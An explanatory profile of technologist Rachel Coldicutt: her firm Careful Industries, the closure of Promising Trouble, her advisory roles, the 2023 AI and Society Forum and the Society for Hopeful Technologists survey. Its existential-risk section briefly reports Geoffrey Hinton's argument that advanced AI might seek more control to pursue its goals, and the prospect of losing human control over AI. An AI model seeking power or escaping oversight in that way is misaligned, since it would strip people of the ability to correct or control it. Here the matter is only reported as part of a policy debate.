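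Promising Trouble, the not-for-profit arm of Careful Industries, has closed. In December 2024 it had a new board, was still looking for a treasurer and was selling tickets for a community technology gathering on 30 January, according to Careful Industries' *Noticings 11* (2024). On 3 February 2025, Careful Industries (2025) announced the closure and said that work would continue under the consultancy's name. Recent biographies of Coldicutt therefore tend to leave Promising Trouble out, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Promising Trouble* lists it as inactive.

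Funding may explain the timing. The broadband funding ran out that month, and the two-year technology grants Power to Change had awarded around January 2023 were also ending. The organisation had been looking for a treasurer only weeks earlier, which suggests it had expected to carry on.

### Teaching people about AI

After the closure, Careful Industries focused on what it called inclusive innovation and "careful AI training and consultancy". Its basic AI course lasts 90 minutes. In spring 2025, Careful Industries ran some sessions for charities and the public sector and others for industry and the civil service. Coldicutt taught small groups with no technical background about AI systems, their environmental and social effects, and AI policy. Participants also got a glossary and a reading list.

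That is a lot to cover in 90 minutes, but the course doesn't try to make anyone an expert user. The firm says many of its clients are leaders who have tried generative AI, or sat through complicated sales pitches, without a chance to ask straightforward questions. It wants them to be able to decide whether a particular tool is worth using. Careful Industries' *Noticings 15* (2025) quotes favourable feedback from Nicola Cooper of Scottish Care, who says the training "gets right beyond the hype", but the firm chose the quotation for an advertisement.

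Coldicutt says AI "isn't a thing, it's lots of things". She compares it to biology, a field that covers many kinds of work. AI ranges from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, to the "annoying little generative AI pop-ups" in office software. She thinks this vagueness benefits the companies selling AI, because someone using a simple chatbot can reasonably believe they are doing something very advanced. A charity under pressure to "adopt AI" can therefore start by asking which kind of AI it would use and for what purpose.

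Careful Industries' *What we talk about when we talk about AI* treats each definition of AI as an attempt to control what counts as AI. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" because he needed a name for a workshop he was proposing, and later said "machine intelligence" was a better choice. Since then, the European Union, the OECD, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and various technology companies have defined AI differently.

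By that reasoning, its own definitions are too. It defines AI technically as a field of computer science that uses advanced methods of computing, and socially as "a set of extractive tools used to concentrate power and wealth". The social definition is a judgement about who profits. It is an odd description of AlphaFold, and it would exclude the sort of community-controlled AI that Promising Trouble's grantees might have wanted to build.

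A longer definition at the end of the post is more useful. It covers what AI systems do, such as analysing data and organising tasks, the energy, water and minerals they depend on, and how their results can be biased or wrong. It also points out that image recognition puts animal faces on video callers and helps astronomers scan billions of galaxies, so the same technology can fairly be called both "mundane" and "revolutionary".

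### "8 billion people, not 8 billionaires"

In 2021 the firm's mission was to give more people the chance to "shape, inform and create new technologies", according to *Careful Industries*, a recruitment profile by Escape the City. Its better-known slogan, "Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires", was the title of a newsletter it sent on 15 November 2023, after the AI and Society Forum. By early 2025 a version of the slogan, with "technology" in place of "AI", had become the mission on the firm's home page.

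The slogan names an opponent and is about who benefits from technology, whereas the earlier mission was about who gets to make it. One of the firm's slides shows eight men who lead or founded large technology companies, including Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman. The slogan also appeared on a T-shirt, which Byford asked for during the interview.

### Getting paid for ethics

Coldicutt told Byford that socially responsible technology was getting "harder and harder" to work in. A growing number of people expected her firm to provide ethics or inclusive design for free, and one told her, in genuine surprise, "It never occurred to me you would need money." She partly blamed the excitement over generative AI, and said people doing her kind of work were being "written out of budget lines". The work has to shape a product from the beginning, but some clients also thought an ethicist could remove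 the bad parts at the end.

Byford, also an AI ethics consultant, said he too did a lot of unpaid work. Both sell these services and neither gave figures, so the interview is better evidence of what the work feels like than of how the market has changed. It might also be easier to charge for this work if there were stronger proof that it helps. There seems to be no independent evaluation of Careful Industries' work. The closest thing to an outside endorsement is that Impact on Urban Health paid for a much longer project with Promising Trouble after their first piece of research together.

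Coldicutt proposed that people in the field organise, almost like a union, instead of competing for tiny amounts of money. During the interview she looked up what technology companies had spent on lobbying in Brussels in 2021 and found a figure of at least €113 million. She had been trying to fund a movement of "progressive technologists", so far without success. By that April her firm was nevertheless surveying people who might want to join one, called the Society for Hopeful Technologists.

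## Public appointments, the AI debate and the Society for Hopeful Technologists

While running Careful Industries, Coldicutt has also served on several public bodies. Most only give advice, so they have less power than their names might suggest.

### Ofcom

Ofcom (2020) announced Coldicutt as one of six new members of its Content Board, for a term from 1 November 2020 to 31 October 2023. Her biographies, including Connected Life Summit's *Rachel Coldicutt OBE* from 2026, describe her as a "non-executive director at Ofcom" from 2020 to 2023. Readers would normally take that title to mean a seat on the board that runs the communications regulator, not the Content Board.

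The Content Board is a committee of Ofcom's main board, required by the Communications Act 2003. It advises on the standards and quality of television, radio and video on demand. Ofcom says Content Board members have significant influence over content decisions, but their role is advisory. "Content Board member" is therefore the accurate title for Coldicutt. The post had little to do with regulating social media under the Online Safety Act, which became law only days before her term was due to end.

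### Government advisory groups and charities

In August 2025 the government announced the full membership of its Digital Inclusion Action Committee, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025). The committee advises the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on helping people who can't get online or can't use digital services. It has three sub-committees, and the UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Committee* page lists Coldicutt on the one that deals with what businesses and charities can do. Other members come from BT, Vodafone and the Digital Poverty Alliance.

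Under the terms of reference in the UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Committee* (2025), only the co-chairs and one independent member of each sub-committee attend the quarterly meetings with the committee's chair, Baroness Armstrong. Coldicutt is not one of them, so her advice has to pass through colleagues before it reaches the main committee or a minister. The UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Committee summary minutes 23 October 2025* record that her sub-committee proposed strengthening device donation, promoting a charter for reusing IT equipment and supporting work on digital identity. The first two proposals fit her argument that people should repair and adapt the technology they already have.

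Her 2026 biography also names her as a member of the Expert Advisory Group for the National Data Library, a government programme to make public-sector data easier to use. The department set up the group in September 2025 and invites members for 12 months at a time, according to the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* page. The group can make recommendations to the department, which seeks ministers' agreement where necessary. Anyone who joined at the start was due for review around September 2026, so this role may have ended. The digital inclusion role appears to be current, though the government also reviews that committee's membership every year.

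The Creative PEC, a research centre on the creative industries, lists her among its Industry Champions. Its profile of her still describes Promising Trouble as operating, so it is not reliable evidence that she is still one. She had already worked with the centre in 2023, when her team published a report with it on responsible innovation in the arts.

Her biographies also mention trusteeships, usually without naming the charities. The Fawcett Society, which campaigns for women's rights, and Battersea Arts Centre in London have been named, but the dates of any service at either are unconfirmed. A trusteeship would carry more authority than her government roles. Trustees control a charity's work, management and administration, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees THE FAWCETT SOCIETY* page.

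### "AI Safety is a Social Problem"

In the summer of 2023 the British government announced an AI safety summit, to be held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its press release quoted five companies and nobody from a university or a charity. Coldicutt responded in her newsletter, *Just enough Internet*, named after a phrase from her farewell talk at Doteveryone.

In *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, Coldicutt (2023) argued that AI safety is mainly a question of power and influence, and that people treat it as a technical puzzle because those who care most about technology tend to be technologists. Because whoever sets the rules for AI will have a great deal of power, and global power if the rules are global, she thought the whole of society should have a say in them.

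She also objected to the summit's scope. The government had included the most capable general models and any narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities", but left out less capable general models and low-risk narrow systems. Whether a system counts as low-risk depends on who decides. An algorithm that wrongly stops somebody's benefits is a serious danger to that person, even though it can't threaten humanity.

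Her argument is strongest on who gets to decide. It is weaker as an account of the whole problem, because even a perfectly democratic body would need to know how to make a powerful AI system follow its rules, a technical question that better representation won't answer.

### The AI and Society Forum

Coldicutt and others spent the summer trying to make the summit broader and more transparent. When that failed, her team at Promising Trouble organised its own event, the AI and Society Forum, for 31 October, the last day of her Ofcom term. It took place at the Wellcome Collection in London, according to Monckton Chambers' *AI and Society Forum event*.

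The organisers released 154 free tickets in three batches and reserved some for each of several groups, including campaigners, academics, funders and businesses. They wrote on the AI and Society Forum booking page that they wanted to make room for people under-represented at the summit and the other events around it.

About 150 people attended, and 40 contributors ran or spoke in 18 sessions. *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (Coldicutt, 2023) lists subjects including racial bias, automation in education, AI at borders and in the justice system, and whether workers could organise. The researcher Abeba Birhane gave a keynote. Some of its themes also appear in her work with colleagues on how hateful material increases as AI companies build larger datasets. Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, joined an afternoon side conversation.

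Coldicutt said the purpose was to write "an alternative agenda" for the summit. But the forum doesn't seem to have published an agreed set of demands, and two weeks later her team was still working out what to do next and asking who wanted to attend further meetings.

A different group, the civil society representatives who did get into Bletchley Park, made the clearest demands. In the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), they called for regulation to deal with well-established harms close to the forum's concerns, such as software that affects workers' pay and automated decisions about social benefits. The communique also suggests that Coldicutt, who had not expected anyone at the summit to welcome a challenge, was a little too pessimistic, since critics attended and used the occasion to make their case. It is less clear whether they changed anything. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023),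 the UK government thanked civil society for helping to shape the conversation, but it had published that document before the summit began.

### Existential risk

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In her January 2025 interview with Byford, Coldicutt said that "a lot of the existential risk people", along with OpenAI, Elon Musk and the Tony Blair Institute, were "knowingly overstating" the impact of AI. She thought they did so because they would gain a lot even if the other side met them only partway, and that people who try to be honest can't compete with this.

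Byford wasn't convinced. He suggested that people who warn of existential risk hold something like a belief system, and might think they weren't hyping the risk enough.

In reply, Coldicutt recalled attending a talk where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, almost laughed at how little he had thought about society while working in the lab. She warned that she might have some details slightly wrong. She found it extraordinary that people treat researchers who admit this as seers and not as pariahs, and asked, "If you're so smart, why didn't you stop?"

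That is a reasonable criticism of Hinton's past judgement, but it isn't evidence that he is exaggerating now. He also answered it when he left Google in May 2023, telling the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He has since argued that many copies of a digital model can share what they learn far faster than people can, and that gaining more control would help a system pursue almost any goal. Either argument could be wrong, but Coldicutt didn't discuss them.

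She also weakened her own accusation later in the interview. Asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, she called belief in it "almost religious". People with a religious belief may be mistaken, but they aren't knowingly overstating anything, so her description is much closer to Byford's view than to her own.

The range of people who share the worry also suggests that it is sincere. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and hundreds of others signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as many academics with no AI product to sell. Signatures can't show how large the risk is, but it is unlikely that so many people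 were knowingly exaggerating.

Coldicutt told Byford that long-term thinking was critical, but that guarding against futures imagined by a small, powerful group was a poor use of many people's time. This argument doesn't depend on whether that group is honest. She wanted more work on present problems, and on alternatives that would be ready when people needed them. There is "a lot of power in making an alternative", she said, whereas people who only mitigate harm are always responding to somebody else's plans.

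But she also said that in policy "more than one thing can happen at once", and by that reasoning a government can regulate benefits algorithms and prepare for a loss of control over AI at the same time. How it should divide its limited money and attention between them depends largely on how likely the worst outcomes are and how soon they might come. She would rather not dwell on that subject.

### Language models, skills and forms

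By 2026 Coldicutt had a definition of AI safety that prioritised present harms. Careful Industries was reviewing the safe adoption of AI in engineered systems for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. In *"I've got an idea!" On pluralism and resisting deskilling*, Coldicutt (2026) explained that the project counted AI as safe only if people could create, deploy, use and maintain it safely. She wrote that if making a system involves exploiting workers or seriously damaging the environment, there is a strong case that the system isn't safe, long before existential risk becomes relevant.

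This definition includes people a test of the finished product would miss, such as the data labellers who prepare AI training data. Her firm was researching their working conditions with the Data Labelers' Association. The drawback is that "unsafe" then covers both low pay for labellers and a control system failure in a power station. Both matter, but they need different remedies, and an engineer would want to know which one a warning was about.

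She wrote the essay on her way home from a workshop in Nairobi, which her firm had run with the Global Center on AI Governance. She had long called large language models, the systems behind chatbots, extractive. In Kenya she became more concerned that a few dominant systems were also making cultures, languages and economies more alike. The workshop discussed AI for protecting wildlife and for farming in a changing climate, areas where Indigenous knowledge is vital. She argued that some of that knowledge may never be readable by a computer, and that some should only make sense to the communities that have looked after it for generations.

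She saw a similar loss in everyday work, where someone who gives a task to an LLM is choosing not to develop their own ability to do it. She compared this to taking the car instead of walking, which is fine on some days but not every day. Her example of what people might lose came from *The Pitt*, a television drama set in a hospital emergency department. When a case has defeated everyone in the room, an experienced doctor says "I've got an idea", and he and his colleagues work out a daring procedure from what they have each seen before.

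The fictional doctor is a good illustration of expertise, but isn't evidence that LLMs are eroding it. As evidence, she cited problems in universities and research by Anthropic, which she said suggested a significant risk of deskilling in some professions. Her emphasis on choice is also a bit surprising, because in 2019 she had warned against making individuals responsible for problems that companies create. An employee whose manager expects an AI-written report by lunchtime doesn't have much choice. She did recognise the wider problem, and argued that the public should have more say in which technologies governments commission.

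Coldicutt published two more essays in June, according to the archive of her *Just enough Internet*. "Forms don't love you back" was about AI and "the coming formification of everything". In "The Sports Car Theory of LLM Adoption", she wondered whether decision makers might stop using LLMs if the tools made them feel stupid.

### From a union to a society

On 27 February 2025, six weeks after telling Byford that people in her field should organise almost like a union, Coldicutt published "A Union for Hopeful Technologists" in her newsletter. She received hundreds of emails about it, and she joined an existing union, United Tech and Allied Workers, after learning more about it. *Help Design the Society for Hopeful Technologists* (Coldicutt, 2025) explains that by April she had decided that what was missing was a professional body, not a union. It would represent people who make and use technology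 but don't want to spread "extractive platform capitalism".

The difference between the Society and a trade union matters most when somebody is in trouble at work. A union can negotiate with an employer over pay and conditions, represent a member at a disciplinary hearing and organise a strike. The Society was meant to speak for its members to the government, the industry and the public. If a programmer refused to work on a surveillance product, the Society could campaign against the product, but she would want a union if her employer tried to dismiss her. She could belong to both, as Coldicutt planned to.

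### The survey

To find out what people wanted from the Society, Coldicutt ran a five-minute survey in April and May 2025, and 522 technologists based in the UK responded. The Society for Hopeful Technologists' *Survey Results* (2025) gives these main findings:

- 90% thought a group representing socially progressive technologists was needed, and the other 10% thought it might be.
- 75% said leading voices in technology did not reflect their ambitions and concerns.
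- 15% felt "unequivocally able" to raise concerns about the social, political and environmental effects of technology.
- 46% would pay a regular subscription, and 50% said "maybe".

The 90% figure is not a reliable guide to opinion among British technologists as a whole. Coldicutt advertised the survey in her own newsletter and asked readers to complete it if they agreed that such a body was needed and would like to be part of it, so high support was to be expected. Respondents were also more likely to work in government, charities, health or education than in industry, and the survey didn't collect demographic information.

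The survey is more useful for deciding what to offer people who were already interested. They seem to have wanted a campaign group run by professionals. More than 85% wanted the Society to present an informed professional view on important issues, promote a progressive vision and respond to government consultations on their behalf. Only 62% wanted it to create professional standards, one of the traditional jobs of a professional body.

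Coldicutt wrote in her summary at the top of the results that 50% would pay a subscription, and the Society repeated this in September. In the detailed results, however, 50% said "maybe", and 46%, or about 240 people, made a firm commitment.

A bigger discrepancy appeared in 2026. The Camp Digital conference's page for her talk cites "our survey of UK tech workers" for the claim that "98% don't feel represented by leading industry voices". The talk's other figure, that 15% feel able to raise concerns, matches the 2025 survey, but the survey's published figure for people who don't feel represented is 75%. The 98% may combine people who gave an uncertain answer with those who said no, but nothing in the results confirms this. The 75% is the figure to use, and it describes 522 volunteers, not the whole UK tech workforce.

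### Has the Society launched?

Coldicutt and eight other volunteers held an organising meeting at the end of August 2025. According to the Society for Hopeful Technologists' *Hopeful Actions* (2025), they put off choosing a legal form and planned to have another organisation handle the Society's money in the meantime. The Society's newsletter had 628 subscribers by then.

A draft charter followed in October. Its supporters would promise to see through hype, expose inequalities that technology creates or worsens, and champion maintenance and sustainable development. They would also "reject the technologies and business models that concentrate power and wealth". The Society for Hopeful Technologists held its first open house on Google Meet in November 2025 and invited the fifty people who attended to discuss the charter.

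In April 2026 Coldicutt wrote that the Society was forming as a co-operative and could launch as a membership organisation in a few weeks. By August it was a certified member of Co-operatives UK, the national body for co-operatives. Its entry in the Co-operatives UK directory, *Society for Hopeful Technologists*, describes it as "a solidarity network of 800+ members" and repeats the 98% figure.

The Society is therefore operating as a network, but it isn't clear whether paid membership has opened. The 800 could be paying members or people who have signed up for news and events, as more than 600 had done before there was anything to join.
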